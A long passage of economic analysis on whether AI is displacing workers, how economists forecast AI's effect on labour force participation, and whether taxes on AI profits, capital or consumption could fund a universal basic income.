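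Over-hiring explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. During the pandemic, employment in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed group. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, and by late 2022 exposed occupations were back to their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed group. The other 17 points were lost after that. Leaving out technology companies, which did much of the over-hiring, changes the results only slightly.

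Young people may be struggling to find work in all occupations, not just those exposed to AI. In the United States, hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022, which is worst for people who don't yet have a job. A general slump would hit exposed occupations harder if more of their workers start after university, at 22 or later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

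AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is unclear. The 19% figure is better treated as an upper estimate than as a measurement.

### What this means for a basic income now

American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, and the European Central Bank also judges AI's effect on total employment to be muted so far, according to *AI and the US Labour Market*. Even if AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing office jobs, they would be less than 1% of American employment. No country has a large population of workers whom AI has permanently displaced, so displacement gives little reason to introduce a UBI today. The people who may need help are mostly new graduates, whom unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover.

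The data are a much weaker guide to the next ten years. The Danish study covers early chatbots, and the payroll records end in June 2026, before much of the improvement in OpenAI's agents between March and October. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse, so one would expect a calm labour market whether AI remains a tool or is on its way to full automation.

A gradual fall in labour demand would also be hard to detect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced labour demand by 0.35% a year more than new tasks raised it. At that rate, the gap over two years would be 0.7%, well within the 2% that Humlum and Vestergaard cannot rule out.

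### Signs of lasting displacement

If new work replaces the old, people displaced by AI should eventually find jobs of similar quality. If it doesn't, one would expect their pay to fall, more of them to stay unemployed for a long time, and the labour share of income to decline.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. Davis (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that since late 2022 average pay had grown faster in the most exposed American industries than in the country as a whole. Such averages can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring low-paid juniors raises its average pay without giving anyone a raise.

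*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It finds that after 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect. The large drop for service workers is hard to attribute to AI, which does little of the work in restaurants or shops. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and the slowdown that followed might account for much of the result.

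The most worrying figures come from *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper. It finds that for new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. This is compatible with the steady salaries in the ADP data, because pay can hold up for those who get the exposed jobs while those who miss out earn less elsewhere. But the figures cover only the start of a career, and displacement would be lasting only if these graduates were still behind several years later.

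Long-term unemployment has risen moderately. In August 2025 about 1.9 million Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, nearly 400,000 more than a year before. Slow hiring lengthens job searches whatever the reason for the slowdown, so the increase would point to AI only if it were concentrated among people from occupations exposed to AI and continued after hiring recovered. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so labour force participation is relevant too.

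The labour share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in Bureau of Labor Statistics records, which begin in 1947. However, it has been declining since about 2000, long before generative AI was in use. A sharper fall in heavily automated industries than elsewhere would be better evidence that AI was responsible, especially if the wages of people who left those industries also fell.

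## What experts forecast and where they disagree

Labour market data cannot yet show whether AI will permanently reduce the demand for human work, so the case for a basic income depends heavily on forecasts, which vary enormously. If forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, each new model should bring them closer to agreeing on whether people will need a basic income. But better models will do much less to resolve the disagreement if it is mainly about what very capable AI would do to jobs.

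### The claim that the dispute is about AI

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and less over its current economic impact, how quickly firms would adopt it and how easily it could replace human services. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes this claim and reaches the opposite conclusion.

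*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts. In twelve, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from Korinek and Suh and from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI. In both, machines take over all work within a few decades. Someone who expects that to take much longer can accept the reasoning in both models and still predict modest growth. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does roughly this. He doesn't personally predict 30% growth over the next ten years, partly because he expects it later.

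Some forecasters also disagree about economics. In the GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, doing a third of the economy's work infinitely well would produce only a one-time increase in output. The increase would be less than a fifth at the elasticity of substitution they prefer, 0.3, and half at 0.5. The two analyses assume similar amounts of automation but differ on how much the remaining work limits output.

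Published forecasts rest on each author's own assumptions about both AI and the economy, so comparing them can't separate disagreement about one from disagreement about the other. Karger and colleagues instead gave all participants the same descriptions of future AI and asked what would follow.

### Who took part and what they were shown

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organizations), 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. It took about eight hours to complete, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

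The Forecasting Research Institute's blog post *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which has the same title as the paper, calls the 69 economists in the sample "leading economists", which is generous. The researchers invited Nobel laureates and other famous people, but only two from that group ended up in the sample, and 42% of the economists had fewer than 1,000 citations. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey.

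Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an expert a day | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Quick improvements in fields such as solar cells | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
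| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Could replace nearly the whole team | No human does better than AI |
| Driving | Not everywhere | Anywhere a person can drive | Anywhere, and far more safely than people |
| Housework robots | Slowly load dishwashers in some homes | Do so in any American home at human speed | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

In their scenarios, Karger and colleagues counted AI as having an ability only if it was as reliable as a professional and cost no more. They told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might still delay its use. The scenarios therefore specify what AI can do and leave respondents to judge how widely it will be used and how many workers it will displace.

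On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar chances, with superforecasters at 13%, AI experts at 16% and the public at 18%.

### What economists expect to happen

Respondents forecast the economy twice, once based on everything they believed and once assuming a particular scenario. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

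| | Recent figure | 2050, overall view | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected far less growth than GATE projects. Many pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of chips and power, trade wars or an ageing population to offset some of the gains.

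A participation rate of 55% would be the lowest since the official monthly series began in 1948. Economists expected the rate to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress was slow, mainly because the population is ageing. Rapid progress lowers their forecast by a further 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. But the Congressional Budget Office projects a rate of 62.2% in 2050, which would make the loss about 19 million. Economists may have overestimated the decline that would happen anyway, in which case the survey understates the effect they attribute to AI.

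They expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, apparently because most displaced people would stop looking for work. Unemployment insurance would not reach those people, but a basic income would. The AI experts expected 8% unemployment. In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI might push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, well above both forecasts.

The economists expect that, with rapid AI progress, the American economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7% higher. That strengthens the case for sharing the gains, for example through a basic income, even though most people would still be earning wages.

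In the rapid scenario, AI does at least as well as any human freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper, yet the median economist expected about a fifth of the labour force to be in business and analytical jobs in 2050, much the same as now. For that to happen, either firms would have to be very slow to use AI or AI would have to create a lot of new office work. Economists expected blue-collar work to shrink to 8% of the labour force and care and service work to grow to 57%.

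In the rapid scenario, the typical economist thought there was an 80% chance that participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61%. The economists also differed widely from one another. About a quarter expected rapid AI to raise growth to at least 5% a year by 2030, and their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 46.6%. The median for the rest was 58%, about what economists expect anyway.

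### Measuring where the disagreement comes from

Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find out whether these differences came from disagreement about AI or about its effects. The method measures the spread of possible outcomes by their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, and divides that variance among its sources.

1. For each economist they drew a curve showing how likely that person thought each participation rate was, based on a low, a middle and a high forecast. They did this for the person's overall view and for the rapid scenario.
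2. From these they worked out what the economist must expect if AI progress is not rapid. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance, expects participation of 50% in it and expects 58% overall must expect 60% otherwise.
3. They pooled all the economists' curves and calculated the total variance.
4. They split the total into four parts, according to whether it arose within a scenario or between scenarios, and whether it reflected one person's uncertainty or disagreement between people.

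| Share of the variance in economists' participation forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will come | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will come | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own predictions. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about how AI will affect labor force participation, rather than how capable it will be.

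A rough calculation shows that economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 differ more because they disagree about the effects of rapid AI progress than because they disagree about its likelihood. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario between a 7% and a 20% chance. Participation is about 4 points lower in that scenario than in the slow one, so moving from 7% to 20% lowers an economist's overall forecast by about half a point. But the middle half of forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 50% to 60%, so two economists who agreed on the chance of rapid progress could easily differ by ten points about its result.

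The method would have detected a large dispute about AI if there had been one. Karger and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters who put the chance of rapid progress at 40% and 10%, and who both expect it to raise growth enormously. Differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance in this example, compared with less than 4% in the economists' real participation forecasts.

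### Why the result is weaker for 2050

The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not over the following twenty years. Two economists could both assume the rapid scenario and disagree about 2050 because one expects AI to stop improving in 2031 and the other expects it to take over all remaining work by 2040. The decomposition would count this disagreement about AI as one about economic effects. One superforecaster's median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was zero, because they expected AI to have displaced people from the workforce by then. Those twenty years may well be decisive, since a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Karger and colleagues cite, found a median estimate that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047.

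The 39.7% is therefore best read as the most that disagreement about economics could account for. In the 2030 figures, which don't have this problem, disagreement about effects also far outweighs disagreement about which scenario will occur. The evidence against Cunningham is good for the next few years but much less clear for the period when a permanent basic income would matter most.

The decomposition also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides some disagreement about capability. This probably changes little, because the median economist's participation forecasts for the two differ by only about 2 points in 2050. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario combines office skills with robotics, so two people may have pictured different kinds of AI under the same label. They judge from the written answers that most respondents who departed from the descriptions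 assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots.

The forecasts may be too cautious, because respondents saw past data displayed prominently beside each question, which could have drawn their answers towards historical trends. The headline median of 55% for the rapid scenario also depends on weighting. Participants were more junior and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists. Without these weights the median is 58%. Only about 60 economists answered the question, so a few people can change the result substantially.

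### The scenarios and AI in December 2026

The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has already reached part of its slow scenario for 2030. In that scenario, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert a day. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 could already do that in early March. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and in October OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the company's own four-to-eight-hour tasks.

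Driverless taxis work in only some cities, as in the slow scenario, and robots were still poor at simulated housework in 2025. By 2030, AI may be close to the rapid scenario in desk work but close to the slow one in housework. Nobody in the survey forecast labor force participation for exactly that combination.

The 39% chance that economists gave the slow scenario now looks too high, at least for office work. But if every economist moved all of that 39% to the moderate scenario, the expected participation rate in 2050 would fall by less than one percentage point. Economists who hold these views could therefore still see little reason for a basic income even if AI improved much faster than they predicted.

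### A second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also put a shorter version of the same questions to its regular expert panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The main survey's median is lower than its 14% average because a few economists gave much higher figures.

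Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations may be shifting toward faster AI progress. But respondents to their questionnaire were told that in June 2025, 361 experts had already predicted, on average, that 22% of future judges would choose the rapid scenario. The panel's members may instead have been more optimistic about AI all along.

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely, yet they forecast slightly higher participation in 2050 overall, at 60%, and the same 55% in the rapid scenario. This is further evidence that beliefs about AI and beliefs about jobs are only loosely connected. Given the same description of rapid progress, the panel's 51 computer scientists expected participation of 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. They may understand better than the economists what the AI systems in that scenario could do after 2030, or they may underestimate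 how slowly firms change.

### What they think of a basic income

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies, including a basic income that would pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month on top of existing programmes, funded by a 15% value-added tax. This is close to Yang's 2020 plan, but with a higher tax.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' expected effect on participation in 2030 (overall view / rapid scenario) |
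|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 / +1 point |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 / 0 |
| Large public investment in AI | 55.8% | 44.6% | 0 / 0 |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 / −2 points |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 / 0 |
| Guaranteed public jobs | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 / +2 points |

Economists were almost evenly split between supporting the basic income and opposing it (38.2%), and the rest were unsure. Among the public, 30.3% opposed it. More economists opposed the job guarantee and the electricity tax than the basic income. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the basic income as the policy economists viewed most negatively, which is true of its expected effect on participation but not of support.

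Economists expected a basic income to take roughly as many people out of the labour force by 2030 as a shift from slow to rapid AI progress would. A 2-percentage-point fall in participation would be about 5.5 million people. They thought some people, particularly second earners and older workers, would no longer need a job. A minority thought $1,000 a month was too little to have much effect. Economists expected no change in GDP growth.

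The question combined a payment with a particular tax, and several economists objected that the tax would discourage spending and production. Someone who would support a basic income funded from AI profits might have answered no, so the results are weak evidence of what economists think about plans like Altman's.

The researchers also didn't ask whether people would support a basic income in each scenario, so the survey can't show how far support would grow if AI became much more capable. In written answers, one economist argued that in the rapid scenario a basic income could "quell social unrest", and another that $1,000 would discourage work less in a much richer country. A third thought no American government could survive unemployment above 15% to 20%, and so expected the country to separate income from employment in some way. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic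 income inevitable. But people may expect a basic income without wanting one, and a handful of quotations can't show how many economists would change their minds.

Retraining was the policy the economists favoured most, but it might lose support if AI advanced quickly. Several doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved, and one expected that human skill would eventually stop being the main source of output.

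More than a third of economists supported a basic income although their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was only 5%, so many of them presumably had reasons unrelated to mass job loss. The same seems true of the American public, which expected labor force participation to fall less than economists did, to 60% in 2050, but was still more likely to want a basic income.

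## Whether AI could pay for a basic income

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists about a basic income that came with a 15% value-added tax. People who want a basic income because of AI usually hope to fund it instead from the income that AI earns for its owners. This assumes that the income will be large and that the state will be able to collect enough of it.

### The size of the bill

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP. Porter (2025), in *Why Universal Basic Income Still Can’t Meet the Challenges*, estimates that paying every adult $53,000 a year, the median earnings of American workers, would cost over $14 trillion, or about 45% of GDP. Federal, state and local taxes combined have been below 30% of GDP every year since the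 1960s.

Porter thinks the smaller payment is too small and the larger one unaffordable. Yang's $1,000 a month would give two parents with two children $24,000 a year, about 25% below the poverty line. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, Santens replies that a basic income is a floor under people's earnings and was never meant to replace them. That is a good answer if most people have jobs, but a weaker one if AI takes the jobs, because many people would then have only $12,000 a year.

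Porter concedes that if machines needed no workers, they might produce so much that the money would be easy to raise. The same $14 trillion would be only 15% of an economy three times as large. He worries more about power in that case, since the people who own the machines would probably decide how much everyone else received.

These are gross costs. If the net cost is about a sixth of the gross, as Widerquist estimated, the $3.1 trillion falls to roughly $500 billion. However, *The Falling Cost of a Floor* (Angeloni, 2026) reports that Widerquist and his co-author Jack Rossbach have since corrected the estimate upwards. Mass displacement would also narrow the gap between net and gross cost, as it did in the village, so a government that expects it should budget for close to the gross figure.

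### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculates how productive AI must become for taxes on its earnings alone to fund the $1,000 a month. He assumes that no new jobs appear.

1. Machines do a fraction a of all tasks and people do the rest. The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1.
2. AI makes machines γ times as productive at their tasks as earlier automation did. The owners of capital then receive a share R of national income:

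   R = (γa)^(1/σ) ÷ (Aκ)^((1−σ)/σ)

   Here A is the general efficiency of the economy, and κ is the value of all capital divided by a year's output.
3. Operating costs use up a fraction c of the owners' income, and the state collects a fraction Θ of the rest. Its revenue, as a share of GDP, is Θ(1−c)R.
4. The state can afford a basic income that costs a share B of GDP when Θ(1−c)R = B. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

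   γ* = (1/a) × (B ÷ (Θ(1−c)))^σ × (Aκ)^(1−σ)

| Input | Value | Where Nayebi gets it |
|---|---|---|
| B, cost of the payment | 11% of GDP | $12,000 a year per adult |
| Θ, public capture | 14.5% | Large companies' effective federal tax rate, 13% to 16% |
| c, operating costs | 60% | An estimate of OpenAI's gross margin |
| a, tasks machines do | 42% | Employers' forecast for 2027 |
| σ | 0.66 | Midpoint of published estimates, 0.45 to 0.87 |
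| κ | 3.28 | American saving, growth and depreciation rates |
| A | 1.068 | American productivity in 2024 relative to 2017 |

B ÷ (Θ(1−c)) is 0.11 ÷ 0.058, or 1.90, and raising it to the power 0.66 gives 1.53. Aκ is 3.50, and raising it to the power 0.34 also gives 1.53. Multiplying the two results and dividing by 0.42 gives a threshold of 5.6, meaning AI would have to be about that many times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks machines do. Setting A to 1 lowers the threshold to 5.4. If the state captured a third of the income instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2.

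Nayebi then estimates when AI might reach the threshold. He starts from γ = 1 in 2025, which assumes that AI has so far added nothing. If γ doubled every year, AI would get to the threshold around 2028. If it doubled every two years, the date would be about 2031, and doubling every five or ten years would push it to 2038 or 2052. He cites evidence for both fast and slow doubling. The length of software tasks that AI can finish had been doubling every seven months when he wrote, while a calculation from the scaling of language models implies a doubling time of about nine years. Neither measures γ, which is an average over all the work machines do, including in factories and warehouses.

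### How much of the income the state must take

The figure of 1.90 in the calculation is the value that R must reach. The owners of capital would therefore have to receive 190% of national income, which is impossible. With Nayebi's inputs, R passes 100% when γ reaches about 3.6, so no economy could reach the threshold of 5.6. If the owners received all of national income, costs used up 60% of it and the state took 14.5% of the rest, the state would collect 5.8% of GDP. That is enough for about $6,300 per adult, roughly half the payment. Under the policies Nayebi takes as his starting point, no level of AI capability would fund the basic income.

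The threshold of 3.2, with a third of the income captured, is at least possible, but it requires the owners of capital to receive 83% of national income. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) puts capital's share of American income at about 34% now and 60% by 2060 if automation speeds up tenfold.

The 60% for operating costs is probably too high, because much of what an AI company spends goes to the owners of chips and data centres, whom the state can also tax. The next table leaves out operating costs and shows what fraction of all capital income the state would have to collect, assuming that the payment grows in line with GDP.

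| Payment | Capital's share 34% | Capital's share 60% | Capital's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 per adult (11% of GDP) | 32% | 18% | 11% |
| $53,000 per adult (45% of GDP) | More than all of it | 75% | 45% |

The state would need this money on top of what it already collects from capital, because current revenue pays for other things. Nayebi overlooks this, since his 14.5% is roughly what large companies already pay. The top row still seems achievable for a country that can enforce the tax. The bottom row would require either full automation or a tax rate close to confiscation.

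Nayebi holds several other things fixed, and the most important is the share of tasks that machines do. He argues that this makes his estimate conservative, because wider automation would lower the threshold. But if people still do 58% of tasks and the tasks complement each other, more productive machines should raise wages and shrink the owners' share, as in the complements case of the worked example in the section on economic models. Many people would then not need the payment.

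He avoids this result by making AI increase the weight of the automated tasks in the economy. He notes that if AI only made each machine more productive, its effect on the owners' share would shrink towards zero. His choice makes the owners' share rise with capability by assumption. It also has the odd effect that doubling AI capability cuts output by 60% when half the tasks are automated, σ is 0.5, and there are equal amounts of machines and labour. The formula is therefore useful as a budget constraint, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will produce the money.

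He also assumes that the saving rate stays the same however heavily the state taxes capital, and leaves out companies that shift profits between countries. A higher Θ may also raise c, if public ownership or regulation makes AI more expensive to run. The state would gain nothing by doubling its share if costs rose from 50% to 75% at the same time.

The 2025 version of the paper mainly argued that foreseeable progress in AI capability could bring a productivity gain of five or six times, and it gave dates. The current version, *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, has the same formula but is mostly about institutions. The impossible 190% is a good reason for this change of emphasis. Nayebi argues that governments can't manage the threshold with "a single benchmark score or countdown date". He wants tax authorities to publish the share of AI profits they really collect, and other agencies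 to track costs, market concentration and benefits to workers. He distinguishes the headline tax rate from effective capture because a levy that drives companies away can raise the headline rate without changing effective capture. He cites Abu Dhabi's public investment funds as proof that a state with the right institutions can turn concentrated profits into public wealth.

### Whether there will be rents to collect

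Competition between AI companies is good for customers but makes it harder to fund a basic income from AI profits. In Nayebi's model, funding is easiest under a monopoly, because the state can tax its excess profits. Most of the drop in revenue comes with the first few competitors, and beyond about ten companies, adding more makes little difference. A government that breaks up AI companies would therefore have less profit to tax. Nayebi doesn't recommend monopoly, however, since dependence on one company might do more harm than the revenue does good.

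Chips may not earn their owners large profits forever either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) compares two theoretical cases. If computing power is one input among several and AI keeps getting more out of each chip, income from owning chips can shrink almost to nothing once demand for AI's output stops growing. If computing capacity sets a hard limit on how much AI can produce, and people want more than that, the income persists. Today's chip shortage resembles the second case, but nobody knows whether it will last.

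Song also examines whether the money people save on automated goods will go to owners of land and other things in fixed supply. That happens only if total spending on automated goods falls. If people buy so much more of the cheaper goods that total spending on them rises, rents on land fall. A plan to fund a basic income from land therefore depends on how much AI-made output people want, which economists can't yet estimate.

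### What happens to tax revenue when a job disappears

Supporters of a basic income often say that people need it because AI is eliminating work, yet they propose to fund it largely by taxing work and income more. Demokraatti's *Tekoälymurros taisi tappaa haaveet perustulosta* (2026) quotes Pasi Moisio, a research professor at the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, who sees this as a contradiction in the European debate. Value-added tax only partly solves the problem, because most people pay it out of their wages.

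Suppose an employee earns $50,000 and the state collects 30% of it. The employer replaces the employee with AI, sells the same goods at the same price and pays 25% tax on the extra profit. Half of what the AI company charges is profit, which the state can also tax at 25% if the company is based in the country.

| | AI costs $45,000 a year | AI costs $5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on the wage | $15,000 | $15,000 |
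| Tax gained on the employer's profit | $1,250 | $11,250 |
| Tax gained if the AI company is at home | $5,625 | $625 |
| Net loss, AI company at home | $8,125 | $3,125 |
| Net loss, AI company abroad | $13,750 | $3,750 |

The state loses money in every case, even before it gives the former employee anything. Taxing profits at 30%, the same rate as wages, would shrink the loss but not remove it. Even with cheap AI from a domestic company, the state would be $750 short. It could recover the rest if the employee found another job or if cheaper production made the economy grow. So-so automation, which saves the employer little, is the worst case for the treasury because there is hardly any new profit to tax.

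### Which taxes last

Growiec and colleagues work out how each tax would perform as automation spreads. A tax on AI services, often called a token tax because companies sell AI output in units called tokens, would fall on fewer and richer people than a tax on other capital, because AI ownership is even more concentrated. But AI software's share of national income shrinks towards zero in all their scenarios, and the tax revenue shrinks with it. Physical capital, including chips and robots, keeps a stable or rising share, so a tax on it would continue to raise revenue.

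| Tax on | While people do some essential work | If AI does all essential work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Still raises a lot | Fades to nothing | Falls as need rises |
| Consumption | Works | Works only on what people consume | Takes back part of the payment |
| AI services | Helps at first, then fades | Fades | Companies can adjust the price they report |
| Capital, chips and robots | Keeps working | Becomes nearly the whole tax base | Owners can move abroad |
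| Land and energy | Limited | Probably more | Small share of income now |

Taxes on land and on data centres' electricity use would be hard to avoid, because land can't leave the country and meters already record the electricity. However, income from natural resources is less than 5% of national income, and even a 100% tax on it would cover less than half of the $12,000 payment.

Porter thinks it "a bit ridiculous" to fund people without work by taxing what they buy. The objection is fair if recipients do most of the spending, but a consumption tax also reaches the owners of AI whenever they spend their profits. Growiec and colleagues agree with Korinek and Lockwood that such a tax could raise much of the needed revenue while wages decline. It would no longer raise enough if AI companies put most of their output into building more AI, because the tax doesn't apply to output that people don't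 consume.

Under another proposal, companies would have to buy permits from the state before they build chips or robots, and the state would pay the revenue to everyone as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to dodge than a tax on profits, because the state collects the money before the machines exist. The scheme would need close monitoring of where companies build.

### A payment that keeps up with growth

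The size of the payment also has to change over time. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed basic income soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. The table shows the share of GDP needed each year for a payment that initially costs 11% of GDP, if it rose only with prices and the number of adults stayed the same.

| Economic growth | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 9.0% | 7.4% |
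| 5% a year | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The last row uses roughly the growth rate that Korinek and Suh's simulations imply for full automation. If the simulations are right, a modest basic income would be cheap within a decade, and the government could fund it without unusual taxes. Recipients could buy as much as before, but capital owners would be vastly richer and could outbid them for housing and anything else in limited supply.

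The American poverty line shows that governments do let such amounts fall behind incomes. Officials have raised it only in line with prices since 1969, so the line for a family of four rose from $3,386 in 1967 to $31,812 in 2024 without buying any more. Angeloni reports that the cost of ending poverty in the United States has fallen by 71% since 1967, presumably relative to the size of the economy. The cost fell partly because the poverty line's purchasing power stayed the same while the economy grew.

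Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own profits, and suggest linking the payment to total capital income. Universal basic capital, which gives people a stake in capital, would create this link automatically. But a payment tied to capital income would shrink when profits fall, which is a serious drawback for someone with no wage.

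### What simulations say about the choice of tax

Benzell and Ye's simulations show how much the choice of tax could matter. Their model divides the world into 17 regions, with people who work, save and retire, and companies that adopt new technology only when doing so is profitable. In the main AI scenario, automation speeds up tenfold and American GDP in 2050 is more than 70% higher than it would otherwise be. They then add a basic income of $5,000 a year for American adults, on top of existing welfare, which would cost a bit over 4% of today's GDP.

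| Source of money | Effect on the bottom 76% of earners | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher personal taxes of all kinds | Better off | GDP 2% to 3% lower by 2050 |
| Higher income tax on top earners | Better off, and their favourite option | GDP 2% to 3% lower by 2050 |
| Value-added tax | Better off | GDP 2% to 3% lower by 2050 |
| Corporate tax in the US alone | Worse off | Companies leave and the tax base shrinks |

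A loss of 2% to 3% is small next to a gain of more than 70%. People in the top 24% of earners would be worse off than without the basic income, but the country could afford it. The payment is fixed in 2022 dollars, so it would shrink as a share of the economy, and a payment that kept up with growth would cost more.

The corporate tax result conflicts with Nayebi's. In his formula, raising the state's share of AI profits from 14.5% to a third cuts the required capability almost in half. In Benzell and Ye's model, a country that raises its corporate tax alone drives away the businesses it wants to tax and leaves every group worse off. The results differ because only Benzell and Ye's model lets businesses move abroad. It may exaggerate how easily they can move, since a company can't relocate a finished data centre. But the company can build the next one elsewhere, so the threat is real over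 ten or twenty years. Benzell and Ye note that an international agreement on higher corporate taxes would make this source of money more attractive. A country acting alone could also base a company's contribution on its sales there, as one scheme for universal basic capital proposes, so that moving the headquarters would save it nothing.

Benzell and Ye's good results for income tax depend on how much people still earn. Even with automation ten times as fast, workers receive 40% of American income in 2060, and the annual pay of the top 4% of earners rises by $350,000, which leaves plenty of income to tax progressively. The annual pay of the bottom 76% rises by only $10,000, so a $5,000 payment would noticeably help them.

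In a harsher version of the scenario, AI strongly favours the most skilled. The bottom 76% of earners see their share of national income fall from 22% to 4%, everyone in that group born before 2060 is worse off than without AI, and AI adds only half as much growth. An income tax on top earners could still fund a basic income in this case, because the gains go to salaried people in the country. The tax would not work if almost nobody had a salary. Benzell and Ye didn't simulate a world in which capital receives 90% of income or more. They plan to, but say this is difficult partly because such scenarios clash with governments' existing budget plans.

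### Countries that import AI

Most countries will buy AI from companies in the United States or China. Growiec and colleagues account for this by letting foreigners own part of a country's capital and AI. The income from that part goes abroad, where the country can't easily tax it. Inequality among residents may fall, because fewer of them are AI millionaires, but there is less income to share. They note that the effect would be the same if AI systems ever came to control their own earnings, since residents would lose that income too.

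How much this matters depends on the price of AI. In the example of the replaced employee, a foreign AI company that charges $45,000 raises the treasury's loss from $8,125 to $13,750. If it charges $5,000, the loss rises only from $3,125 to $3,750, because most of the saving stays with the local employer. Competition among AI companies helps countries that import AI, but it reduces the profits that countries with AI companies hope to tax. Importing countries would lose the most revenue if a few suppliers could charge almost as much as a worker costs.

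Benzell and Ye describe another way these countries could lose. Investors move their money to where AI is most profitable, which raises interest rates everywhere and makes automation too expensive for countries with cheap labour. In their main scenario, China doesn't adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, and world GDP in 2050 is almost the same as without faster automation, although American GDP is much higher. In the more extreme cases, so much capital leaves Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa that governments there can't pay for the welfare they have already planned. They couldn't fund a basic income during that period, even with little automation at home. In the longer run, Benzell and Ye expect fast growth to give governments more revenue than they need.

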